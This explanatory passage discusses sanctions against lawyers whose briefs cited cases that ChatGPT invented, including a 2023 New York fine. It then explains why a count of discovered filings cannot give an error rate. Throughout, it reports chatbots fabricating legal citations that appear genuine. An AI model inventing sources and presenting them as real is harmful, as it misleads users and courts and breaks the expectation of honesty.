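Legal filings are one of the few places where hidden errors are regularly found, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every case cited and can easily show that one doesn't exist. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. The story made news around the world, yet Blanchard and colleagues note that lawyers in several jurisdictions have faced sanctions for such filings.

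Publicity about these errors has therefore not stopped lawyers from using AI output without checking it. Much like a standing warning, it lets lawyers learn that chatbots invent cases, but not which of their own citations are invented. The number of lawyers it persuaded to check is unknown, because invented cases caught before filing don't appear in court records.

For the same reason, the number of discovered filings does not give an error rate. Suppose courts find 1,000 filings with invented citations in a year. If lawyers used AI for a million filings and courts caught half of the bad ones, 0.2% of those filings contained invented citations. If lawyers used it for 100,000 and courts caught a tenth, the figure is 10%. A rising count may mean that lawyers have become more careless, that they are using AI more often, or that judges and opponents have become better at spotting invented citations.
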